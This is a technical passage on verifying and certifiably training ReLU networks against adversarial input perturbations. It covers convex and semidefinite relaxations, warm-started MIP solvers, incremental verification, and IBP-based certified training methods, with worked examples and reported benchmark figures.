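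Salman and colleagues show that putting multipliers on the original network equations gives the same optimum as using the triangle. For example, the decomposition above uses the true function $\max(0,s_i)$ and still gives −0.5.

To measure the barrier in practice, they solved the relaxation exactly, including two linear programs per neuron to find its limits. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows bounds on the adversarial error of three networks that classify digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The MIP solver had an hour per problem, and the table gives a range where some images remained undecided. The last column uses the quick, fixed choice of multipliers from Wong and Kolter's method.

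| Training | Radius | Error found by PGD | MIP | Best triangle bound | Quick triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving the relaxation exactly lowers the error bound by about ten percentage points on the first two networks, but most of the gap remains. On the third network, the quick bound is already close to the exact error. The barrier is therefore a much smaller obstacle for networks trained on a relaxation, and Salman and colleagues say it need not prevent successful certified training.

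A method can escape the barrier if it does more than relax each activation function on its own:

- The inequalities of Anderson and colleagues relax a neuron together with the linear layer before it. Active Set and Saddle Point use them, as does *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), whose fast propagation method certified more than the best triangle bound could. De Palma and colleagues caution that this method handles only two constraints per neuron at once, so its bounds may sometimes be looser than the triangle's.
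- Multi-neuron relaxations such as PRIMA add constraints that link neurons.
- Semidefinite relaxations include products of neuron values.
- Branching removes the relaxation from one neuron after another.

Combining exact and first-order methods can also help. On small fully connected digit networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing bounds for some neurons with a MIP solver, then ran β-CROWN with branching. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, this certified 69.9% of the images, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA and 16.0% for CROWN alone.

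### Semidefinite relaxations

The conditions $h\ge 0$, $h\ge s$ and $h(h-s)=0$ describe a ReLU exactly. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the quadratic equation but treats each product of two variables as a separate entry in a matrix $Z$. For values the network actually computes, $Z=vv^\top$, where $v$ lists the number 1, the inputs and the neuron values. The relaxation replaces this equation with the weaker requirement that $Z$ be positive semidefinite, which means that $y^\top Zy\ge 0$ for every vector $y$. Since $Z$ has an entry for every pair of neurons, it can capture relations between neurons that are lost when the triangle relaxation is applied to each neuron separately.

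In the two-neuron network, let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_1-h_2$. Adding the neurons' quadratic equations and rearranging gives

$$(p-x_1)^2+(q-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2\le 2 .$$

Therefore $p\le x_1+\sqrt2\le 1+\sqrt2$, and the margin is at least $2.5-1-\sqrt2$, or about 0.09. This bound is also the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation. It certifies the network without cuts or branching, though the true minimum margin is 0.5.

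The matrix is the main drawback. With 5,000 neurons it has about 25 million entries, and the work per iteration of a standard interior-point solver grows with the cube of its dimension. SDP-FO, a first-order solver for this relaxation, needs less memory but is still slow. Wang and colleagues put it at two to three GPU-hours per image and rival class. Their comparison on 200 images per network shows the percentage certified and the average time per image:

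| Method | Digits, CNN-A-Adv, radius 0.3 | Colour, CNN-A-Mix, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 23.5%, 0.4 s |
| SDP-FO | 43.4%, over 20 hours | 39.6%, over 25 hours |
| PRIMA | 44.5%, 136 s | 37.5%, 34 s |
| β-CROWN with branching | 70.5%, 21 s | 41.5%, 50 s |
| Upper limit from attacks | 76.5% | 53.0% |

The semidefinite bound is far tighter than CROWN's, but branching with cheap bounds certifies more images in much less time.

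Low-rank solvers shrink the problem by writing $Z=YY^\top$, where $Y$ has few columns. For a matrix of dimension 1,000, two columns mean 2,000 variables instead of about 500,000. This form makes $Z$ positive semidefinite automatically, but the problem is no longer convex. The solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's global minimum, and reporting that value as a lower bound would be unsound. Dual methods give a valid bound whenever they stop, but a low-rank solver first needs a certificate, a set of multipliers that proves its solution is globally optimal.

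*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank approach to the tighter doubly non-negative relaxation. It represents each neuron by its output $h$ and by $h-s$, neither of which can be negative, and requires every product of such quantities to be nonnegative too. In the two-neuron network, this requirement excludes the semidefinite optimum, which assigns the product $(h_1-s_1)(h_2-s_2)$ a value of about −0.21.

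The method matched the exact MIP answer in 95% of cases on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. When Zhang and colleagues varied the width and depth, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two tests, and the low-rank solver reached its global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. All the networks were small and untrained, so whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained ones is unknown. Exact solvers handle ten hidden neurons easily, so the results measure the relaxation's tightness but don't show that it saves time.

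The bottleneck is certifying that the low-rank solver's solution is optimal. With the extra constraints, many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may not certify the solution even when it is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the other sets for one that does. The search never certified a suboptimal solution, but in 0.075% of cases it timed out although the bound matched the exact answer. It also requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original with an interior-point method, so the full procedure does not yet scale. In a timing test on a toy network, the low-rank solver's time grew roughly linearly, while the direct solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The test excluded the certificate search and used a single fixed point as input.

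## Warm-starting the exact solver

A gradient attack or a first-order bound often leaves an input undecided, but an exact solver can still use the results. Giving the solver these results before its search begins is called a warm start.

| Result of a cheap method | Use in the exact solver | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Input found by an attack | first incumbent | saves little or no time |
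| Limits on each neuron | smaller big-M constants, fewer binaries | slower search if loose, wrong answers if invalid |
| Multipliers or other scores | order in which the solver splits neurons | larger search tree |
| Search tree from earlier weights | starting set of branches | more branches to bound |

Only invalid bounds can make the final answer wrong. The other results affect the solving time, as long as the solver closes every branch.

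An attack point is the easiest result to pass to the solver. A forward pass on any allowed input gives the value of every neuron and binary variable, which together form a complete feasible solution of the program. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, report that Gurobi found no solution within an hour on some wide, deep networks, although any random input would have supplied one.

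### A good start is not a proof

In the two-neuron network with margin $m=2.5-h_1-h_2$, suppose PGD starts at $(0.1,\,0)$. Both neurons are active at this point, so the margin is $2.5-2x_1$, or 2.3, and its gradient is $(-2,\,0)$. One signed-gradient step to the edge of the box reaches $(1,\,0)$, where the margin is 0.5.

This is the true minimum, but the proven bound is still −0.5 because the relaxation has not changed. The solver must still solve the same five linear programs to prove that no input gives a lower value.

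If only the sign of the margin matters, a start with a negative margin immediately proves that the minimum is negative. A start with a positive margin closes no branches, because the solver must still prove a positive bound for each one. An incumbent is more useful when training requires the exact minimum, since the solver can then discard every branch whose bound has reached the incumbent's value. The solver can also use the incumbent to tighten the neuron limits, which was enough to certify this network without branching. In the programs for altered training data, starting from strong attacks found by local search also shortened the proof of optimality.

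### Searching for better inputs

Within a region where no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear. The Relax-and-Walk method of Tong and colleagues uses this in a local search:

1. Solve the linear relaxation of the whole program and take its input as the starting point.
2. Fix every neuron in the state it has at that input, and solve a linear program for the best input in the region.
3. If the result is an improvement, move slightly further in the same direction to enter the next region, and repeat step 2.
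4. When progress stops, force some neurons into the opposite state, solve the relaxation again and start another search.

In the two-neuron network, both neurons are on at $(0.1,\,0)$, and the first regional linear program already finds a margin of 0.5.

The researchers ran Relax-and-Walk and Gurobi for an hour each on 50 images of digits, using a classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. The attacker could change the pixels by a total of 5, a different limit from the box used elsewhere. Relax-and-Walk's result was at least 1% better than Gurobi's for 68% of the images, and Gurobi's was at least 1% better for 30%. For 10% of the images, only Relax-and-Walk found an adversarial example.

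The comparison did not include PGD, which takes far less time. Relax-and-Walk can also be slow for a warm start. On random networks with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons, it averaged three local searches in an hour.

The follow-up by Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also titled *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, replaces the linear programs with gradient steps. When progress slows, the method restarts from a randomly perturbed copy of the best input so far. A second version estimates the distance to the next linear region and lengthens steps that would otherwise be too short. This helps in deep networks, where gradients can become very small.

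The researchers tested networks with up to eight layers of 10,000 neurons, for two hours per run. The gradient methods generally did better on large networks, but the earlier linear-programming walk did better on the smallest ones. All the networks had random, untrained weights, and the gradient methods needed tuning. For each network size and method, the researchers tried 45 settings for five minutes on each of five networks, or almost 19 hours in total.

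Neither walk provides a lower bound, so neither can prove that the most damaging input it finds is the worst case. Both could supply an incumbent to an exact solver, but the studies do not measure how much time this would save.

### Keeping binaries only for undecided neurons

A continuous solver can also represent a ReLU exactly. It writes the neuron's input as $s=p-q$ and its output as $h=p$, with

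$$p\ge 0,\qquad q\ge 0,\qquad pq=0.$$

A complementarity constraint requires at least one of $p$ and $q$ to be zero. The neuron is on if $p$ is positive and off if $q$ is positive. The constraint replaces the binary variable but makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves this continuous problem first, then fixes the neurons whose state is clear and solves a smaller MIP, with binaries only for neurons where $p$ and $q$ are both zero. The aim is to find the nearest adversarial example, whose distance gives the largest safe radius around an input.

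On digits, the two stages together took 1.34 seconds, against 10.48 seconds for a full MIP that already used CROWN's neuron limits. On colour images, the times were 5.96 and 17.47 seconds. The reported optimality gaps were 0.004 on digits and 0.0009 on colour images. The digit network is small. Its stated 894 neurons match a count of 784 pixels, 100 ReLUs and ten outputs. Solving the 54 million programs for a hundred passes over MNIST would still take 2.3 years at 1.34 seconds each.

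The reduced MIP proves global optimality only if the fixed states are correct, and solving it does not check them. The one-input network from the first section shows how this can fail. Its margin is 1 at the left end of the interval and 0.5 at the right end. Suppose the continuous solver starts on the left and stops at $x=-1$. The first neuron is clearly off there and the second clearly on, so both are fixed and the reduced program has no binaries. It covers only the left half of the interval and returns a margin of 1.

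When the objective is distance, the same mistake makes the safe radius too large, so the result is not a sound certificate. Passing the input to the full MIP as an incumbent would restore the proof, but the solver would again need a binary variable for every unstable neuron.

### Bounding the minimum from both sides

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same continuous formulation without permanently fixing any neurons. The continuous solver finds real inputs, β-CROWN supplies lower bounds, and branch and bound narrows the gap between the two. The method also uses the on/off pattern from each continuous solution to choose splits.

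On ten digit images at radius 0.1, with a network of two layers of 50 neurons, the continuous solver took an average of 1.36 seconds, compared with 161 seconds for a full MIP. It came within 0.43 of the true minimum, a relative error of about 4%. On 100 colour images at radius 0.03, its average error was 0.003, compared with 0.204 for PGD.

The comparison with PGD is less conclusive than it looks from these figures. PGD took only 0.002 seconds, so it could have restarted hundreds of times during one continuous solve. Li and colleagues also count PGD as failing to produce an upper bound when it finds no adversarial example, but the margin at any allowed input, even a positive margin, is a valid upper bound on the minimum.

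Within the search, each continuous solve starts from the solution and multipliers of an earlier one. A split changes only a few constraints, so most of the equations stay the same. Warm-starting made the solves two to five times as fast on one example, over five rounds of branching.

In another single-case test, Li and colleagues added a bonus to the usual branching score for splits that matched the on/off pattern, and the lower bound rose faster, especially after about 200 rounds. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead scores each open branch by its depth and bound, to search first where an adversarial example seems most likely. This ordering can find such an example sooner, but if none exists, the solver still has to close every branch.

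E-Globe stops when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance, so it proves the minimum only to within that tolerance. Li and colleagues formally class it as incomplete. Its speed advantage over a MIP grows as the tolerance increases.

The published algorithm has one line that implementers should correct. That line updates the global lower bound with the higher of the two new branch bounds, but a valid global bound is the lowest among all open branches. In the two-neuron network, the first split gives bounds of 0.5 and −0.5, so the published rule would set the global bound to 0.5 while one branch is still unresolved.

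### Replaying an earlier search

After a weight update, the old margins and bounds are invalid, but the old splits still divide the problem into a complete set of cases. Incremental verification reuses these cases to check a slightly changed network.

Take the two-neuron network again and change the first neuron's weights from $(1,\,1)$ to $(0.9,\,1.2)$. The old tree has three leaves, and the solver can start with them after recomputing the neuron limits:

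| Old leaf | New lower bound |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ off | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | 0.4 |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | 0.4 |

The new minimum margin is 0.4, at $(1,\,1)$. The earlier attack point $(1,\,0)$ is still a valid incumbent, but its margin is now 0.6, so it is no longer a worst input. Starting from the leaves requires solving three linear programs instead of five.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach in a tool called IVAN. If the old tree still suffices, replaying its leaves saves almost half of the bound computations. To save more, IVAN removes splits that helped little and prioritizes neurons whose splits worked well before. It scores each split by the smaller of the improvements in its two branches.

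This measure can undervalue a split that only helps in combination with another. In the two-neuron network, splitting on $h_1$ leaves one branch with a bound of −0.5, so its score is zero. IVAN would remove that split and keep only the one on $h_2$. With the new weights, one of the two remaining leaves has a bound of −0.4, so the solver has to split on $h_1$ again. It solves four linear programs in total, one more than with the complete old tree.

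Pruning usually helped on larger networks. Ugare and colleagues rounded trained weights to 16 or 8 bits and compared IVAN with verification from scratch:

| Network | Neurons | Speedup, 16-bit | Speedup, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43× | 2.02× |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09× | 1.71× |
| Colour, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52× | 1.78× |
| Colour, wider | 6,244 | 1.87× | 1.53× |
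| Colour, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21× | 1.25× |

The speedups cover only cases that the baseline solved within the time limit. IVAN also solved up to four more cases per test. Hard cases benefited most. In the best one, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Easy cases became slightly slower. On the wider colour network with 8-bit weights, replaying the old tree without pruning took a third longer than starting from scratch. The baseline for these networks used an LP solver, so the gains may differ for a GPU verifier such as β-CROWN.

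IVAN remains sound and complete because it computes a new bound for every leaf and splits again where necessary. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method by Zhang and colleagues that also uses scores to decide which parts of the old tree to revisit.

Reusing the conclusions of an earlier search requires stricter conditions. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of neuron states that no adversarial example can produce. A later check can skip these combinations if it uses the same network and its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the earlier ones. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in tasks such as finding the largest safe radius.

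A weight update can invalidate the guarantee. For the original two-neuron network, the solver can record that no adversarial example has $h_1$ off. If the output weight of $h_2$ then rises from 1 to 1.3, the margin at $(1,\,-1)$, where $h_1$ is off, becomes −0.1. A solver that reused the old record would miss this adversarial example, but IVAN would find it when it recomputed the leaf's bound.

### From one training step to the next

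Ugare and colleagues prove how far the weights can change before a tree stops working, but only for changes to the last layer. Let $B$ be the tree's lowest bound, $c$ the vector that combines the outputs into a margin, and $\eta$ the largest Euclidean length that the relaxed values of the last hidden layer can have. The same tree still proves that the margin is not negative if the weight change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is at most

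$$\frac{B}{\|c\|_2\,\eta}.$$

In the two-neuron network, $B=0.5$, $\|c\|_2=1$ and $\eta=2$, so the output weights can change by a total of 0.25. This matches the earlier finding that either weight can rise to 1.25 before the margin reaches zero.

The experiments above concern rounded weights, so we can only infer whether replay would help between training steps. If a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, rounding changes each by at most about 0.000008 with 16 bits and 0.002 with 8 bits. The Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 typically changes a weight by up to about 0.001 per step, which is closer to the 8-bit case. Gradient steps may also damage a tree more than rounding errors of the same size, because rounding errors partly cancel out, whereas a gradient step changes the weights together to alter the output.

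The more serious problem is the time between visits to an image. With 60,000 images and batches of 100, training returns to the same image after 600 updates, so the stored tree was built for weights that are 600 updates old. Replay seems most promising late in training, when the learning rate is low, or when fine-tuning repeatedly on a few images. Exact training also needs trees that prove the value of the minimum, not just its sign, and these trees are usually larger.

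### Why a warm start can fail

A solver may reject a good input because of numerical tolerances. Continuous solvers often relax the condition $pq=0$ to $pq\le 0.00001$. This permits $p=q=0.003$, so a neuron with input 0 can have output 0.003. The MIP requires an output of 0 whether the neuron counts as on or off, and an error of 0.003 is far above a typical tolerance of 0.000001. Single-precision arithmetic on a GPU can cause smaller errors of the same kind.

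The remedy is to keep only the input, clip it to the box, run the network on it in double precision with the same weights as the MIP, and derive all the neuron values and binaries from that forward pass.

Warm starts can also fail for the linear programs inside the search. The simplex method starts from a basis, a list of variables and constraints that identifies a corner of the feasible region, but a first-order solution may be near-optimal without being a corner. In the two-neuron network, $x=(1,\,0)$ is an optimum of the root relaxation, but it lies halfway along the edge between $(1,\,-1)$ and $(1,\,1)$. The solver would first have to move to a corner. This step, called crossover, can take longer than solving the linear program from scratch.

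Preparation can also take longer than the search it is meant to shorten. On the digit network with 121 unstable neurons, Tjeng and colleagues' solver needed only 0.08 seconds per image once it had the limits, so a continuous solve of more than a second would take longer than it could save. Li and colleagues found that a MIP could finish in milliseconds with few binary variables, but was typically about a hundred times slower than their continuous solver with more than about 120.

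### A practical order

It makes sense to try the quickest methods first and pass on their results only if the input needs an exact solve:

1. Run PGD from several starting points. If the only question is whether the input is robust, stop at the first negative margin.
2. Compute neuron limits for the current weights with IBP, then tighten them for neurons that are still unstable. Compute a first-order lower bound on the margin, and stop if it is positive and certification is the only goal.
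3. If more than about a hundred unstable neurons remain and the attacks disagree, try a continuous solve or a local search for a better input.
4. Rebuild the best input's neuron values in double precision and give the solver the complete solution as its incumbent.
5. If there is a recent search tree for the same image, start from its leaves and recompute every bound. This requires a verifier that accepts an initial tree.
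6. Run the exact search with a binary for every unstable neuron, using scores or on/off patterns only to choose the order of splits. Stop when the sign is certain or, for exact training, when the gap closes.

Timing each step on a small sample of images shows which ones to keep. A two-second step is worth keeping only if it shortens the remaining work by more than two seconds on average. This comparison needs repeating during training because the number of unstable neurons changes with the weights.

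## Training on relaxed worst cases

Even with a good warm start, exact training needs a new search for every example after each weight update. A relaxation replaces the search with a formula, so a GPU can bound the worst-case loss of a whole batch and differentiate the result like any other loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is usually the loosest relaxation in use, yet most of the best training methods rely on it.

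### One step of IBP training

For each neuron, IBP stores the centre $c$ and half-width $r$ of an interval. At the input, $c$ is the original example and every half-width is $\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns them into

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two ends, $c'-r'$ and $c'+r'$, which gives the interval for the next layer.

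At the last layer, IBP bounds the difference between two scores directly, because separate limits for each score would be looser. As in the earlier one-layer solve, let $v_j$ be the difference between the correct class's and the rival's output weights, and let $d_j$ be the difference between their offsets. The lower limit on the margin is

$$\underline m_j=v_j^\top c-|v_j|^\top r+d_j .$$

The IBP loss puts these limits into the cross-entropy formula:

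$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

Backpropagation then runs through the centres and half-widths. The centres carry the usual training signal. The half-widths depend on the weights only through their absolute values, so the gradient through them pulls weights towards zero, most strongly where the incoming intervals are wide.

In the one-input network with margin $2-a\max(x,0)-b\max(-x,0)$, $a=1.5$ and $b=1$, the IBP margin is $2-a-b=-0.5$. The loss has a derivative of 0.62 with respect to each weight. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the weights to 0.88 and 0.38, which raises the IBP margin to 0.74 and the true smallest margin to 1.12. The exact step raised the true margin only to 0.88, because it changed $a$ alone. The IBP step is larger because IBP overestimates the loss, and it also lowers $b$, although the left end of the box was not the worst case.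 Lowering $b$ does no harm here, but a real classifier might need that weight to recognise its inputs.

An interval pass needs two matrix products per layer, one with $W$ and one with $|W|$, while an ordinary pass needs one. An IBP step should therefore take roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary step, or three times as much if the loss also includes the unperturbed example. Either way, it takes far less computation than solving nine mixed-integer programs per image.

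### Initial weights and a growing radius

At the start of training, IBP bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The neuron values hardly grow from layer to layer, because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The interval half-widths add up whatever the signs of the weights, so each linear layer multiplies them by 10. If the interval is centred on zero, the ReLU then halves its width, so the half-width grows by a factor of 5 per layer. After six such layers, an input radius of 2/255 becomes a half-width of more than 120.

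Shi and colleagues (2021) addressed this with a new initialisation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it draws the weights from a low-variance Gaussian so that the bounds do not explode early in training. In the example, weights of 0.02 and −0.02 would keep the half-widths constant. Shi and colleagues also put batch normalisation before every ReLU and add a penalty during the early epochs to balance active and inactive neurons.

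The other safeguard is to start with a radius of zero and increase it slowly. The original IBP method needed hundreds of epochs for this, and Shi and colleagues' changes shortened the schedule. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under common conditions, increases the radius over 20 of 70 epochs on MNIST and over 120 of 240 epochs on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. A common schedule raises the radius exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up phase and linearly after that.

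The original method also shifted gradually from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss:

$$\kappa\,L(f_\theta(x),y)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 to 0 as the radius grew. Later work dropped this transition. Kaulen and colleagues found that it matters after all, and that IBP often does better when training spends more time on the ordinary loss than earlier studies allowed.

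CROWN-IBP tightens the bounds with moderate computation. It uses IBP to bound the hidden neurons and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final margins, so computation grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. Training usually starts with these bounds and moves towards plain IBP. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the final mixture on CIFAR-10, more weight on the CROWN bounds helped at radius 2/255, but at 8/255 the best weight was close to zero.

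### Tighter relaxations train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations interfered more with learning, even though they overestimate the worst-case loss by less. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they applied every relaxation to one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of inputs certified at each radius, and computed the area under the curve.

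| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the move to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. Across four datasets and several networks, no tighter relaxation consistently beat IBP, although CROWN-IBP did slightly better on one network that classified images of clothing.

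The comparison between hBox and IBP is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter on every network. With the weights that let IBP certify the most examples, hBox certifies all of those examples and perhaps more, so its best possible result is at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any pair of relaxations where one is strictly tighter. The lower score for hBox must therefore come from gradient training failing to find better weights.

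They propose two causes. One is that the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, with $x$ between −1 and 1, the network $\max(0,\,x+w)+1$ has a true minimum of 1 for every $w$ between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by 0 when $w\le 0$ and by $x+w$ when $w>0$, so its lower bound on the output is 1 when $w\le 0$ and $w$ when $w>0$. When $w$ is slightly above 0, the bound is close to 0 and its slope is 1, so gradient ascent increases $w$, even though a tiny decrease would restore the bound to 1. IBP gives the correct value of 1 for every $w$ in this range.

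The other proposed cause is sensitivity to weight changes. If training moves the first layer's weights along a line, each IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of the distance moved. CROWN and DeepZ instead use the slope $\overline s/(\overline s-\underline s)$, which contains weights in both numerator and denominator, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can in the worst case be a ratio of polynomials of degree 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient training gets stuck.

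DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, hBox is discontinuous but not sensitive, and CROWN is both discontinuous and sensitive. Only IBP avoids both problems. This pattern fits the results, but the five relaxations differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

A more controlled experiment used deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount at each end. The others widened it by between zero and that amount, in a sawtooth pattern with a chosen number of jumps, so they were strictly tighter but discontinuous. At one setting, the continuous version certified 73.4% of the digits and the sawtooth version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so tightness still helped. With a hundred times as many jumps, the result fell to 68.0%, and with a thousand times as many it fell to 11.3%, about what a network achieves by always giving the same answer.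 This is good evidence that discontinuity alone can ruin training with a tighter bound.

Jovanović and colleagues found it difficult to remove the unwanted properties from existing relaxations. Fixing CROWN's lower slope, for example, removed one kind of jump but introduced another, and none of the modifications they tried outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Another remedy keeps the tight relaxation and changes how the optimiser uses it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

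$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. In the example with the jump at $w=0$, averaging the CROWN bound with $\sigma=0.1$ gives it a slope of about −3.5 at zero. Gradient ascent on the averaged bound therefore moves $w$ left, the correct direction.

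The average has no simple formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE uses only loss values at sampled weights. RGS also needs the gradients of the relaxation but is up to 40 times as fast. In one comparison, they obtained the following certified accuracies:

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
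| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxations perform better, as the theorem on perfect optimisation would suggest. Smoothing lowers the result for IBP, so random perturbations do not improve all training. But the best smoothed network beats ordinary IBP by only 0.65 percentage points, and the method needs a well-chosen $\sigma$. On a small convolutional network, a $\sigma$ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

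### What this implies for exact worst cases

Exact worst cases are tighter than any relaxation, but the evidence does not show that they must therefore train even worse. An exact loss lacks one of the faults proposed to explain the paradox, discontinuity in the weights. The network's loss changes continuously with its weights and input, and the box is closed and bounded, so the highest loss over the box also changes continuously with the weights. In the example above, the exact minimum is 1 on both sides of $w=0$.

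The sensitivity problem can remain. Consider the margin

$$m(x)=\max(0,\,wx+1)-0.5x,\qquad -1\le x\le 1,\; w\ge 1 .$$

The worst input is $x^*=-1/w$, at the ReLU's kink, where the margin has its exact minimum of $0.5/w$. This minimum also has a weight in its denominator, and a deep network could combine many such terms.

A worst input on a kink also gives the exact training loop a wrong gradient, because the conditions of Danskin's theorem fail there. At $w=2$, the smallest margin has a derivative of −0.125 with respect to $w$. If the loop holds $x^*=-0.5$ fixed and differentiates the network there, it gets 0 or −0.5, depending on whether the software treats the ReLU as off or on at zero. The correct derivative is a weighted average of these two values, with weight 0.25 on the "on" case. The same weighting makes the average of the margin's slopes on either side of $x^*$, −0.5 and 1.5, equal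 to zero.

Averaging over perturbed weights would smooth out such kinks, but each sample of the weights would need its own exact solve. Balauca and colleagues used 128 samples to plot their smoothed losses. With 128 samples per example, a hundred passes over MNIST would take 6.9 billion solves instead of 54 million.

Apart from the paradox, training on exact worst cases has another difficulty. It lowers the true loss without making the network easier to verify, whereas IBP training changes the weights until a quickly computed bound can prove robustness. PGD training gives some idea of what might happen, since the worst inputs it finds are often close to the true worst cases. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues withstood a strong attack on 72.4% of the test images, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. An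 exact training loop might have to solve problems this hard at every update.

### Mixing attacks and intervals

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at an attack point and the IBP loss, so several methods combine the two.

**MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average,

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

In the original one-input network, PGD started from the right finds the true worst case, where the loss is 0.47. The IBP loss is 0.97. The mixed loss is 0.72 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.48 with $\alpha=0.02$. Mao and colleagues searched for $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05 at small radii and between 0.4 and 0.6 at large ones. At small radii, giving the IBP loss a weight of a few per cent is therefore enough to make a network certifiable.

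**SABR** runs IBP on a smaller box around an attack point. The small box has radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and its centre $\tilde x$ is the attack point moved inwards until the small box fits inside the original one:

$$L_{\text{SABR}}=L_{\text{IBP}}\big(B_{\lambda\varepsilon}(\tilde x)\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.6$ and an attack that stops at $x=1$, the small box runs from −0.2 to 1. The interval margin is $2-1.5-0.2=0.3$ and the loss is 0.55, much closer to the true worst-case loss than the IBP loss on the whole box. But if the attack stops at $x=-1$, the small box runs from −1 to 0.2 and the loss is 0.40, which is below the true worst-case loss.

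**TAPS** splits the network into a first part $e$ and a second part $g$. IBP encloses the outputs of the first part in a box $Z$, and PGD searches that box for the values that do the most damage in the second part:

$$L_{\text{TAPS}}\approx\max_{z\in Z} L\big(g(z),\,y\big).$$

The box is too large, which raises the loss, while PGD may miss the maximum, which lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller box.

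None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound, so the methods are not certified training in the strict sense, although the literature calls them that. This does not affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network over the full box and its proof does not depend on how the weights were trained.

The attack usually takes most of the computation. Mao and colleagues use eight PGD steps from each of three starting points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, or 24 forward and backward passes before each update. They note that a single-step attack has given similar results in other work. This is probably because certified networks have few unstable neurons and therefore a smoother loss for the attack to maximize.

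*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proposes AD-CERT, which keeps the IBP term but replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. It first trains a teacher network against PGD attacks. The new network must then reproduce, at the attack point $x'$, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original input:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

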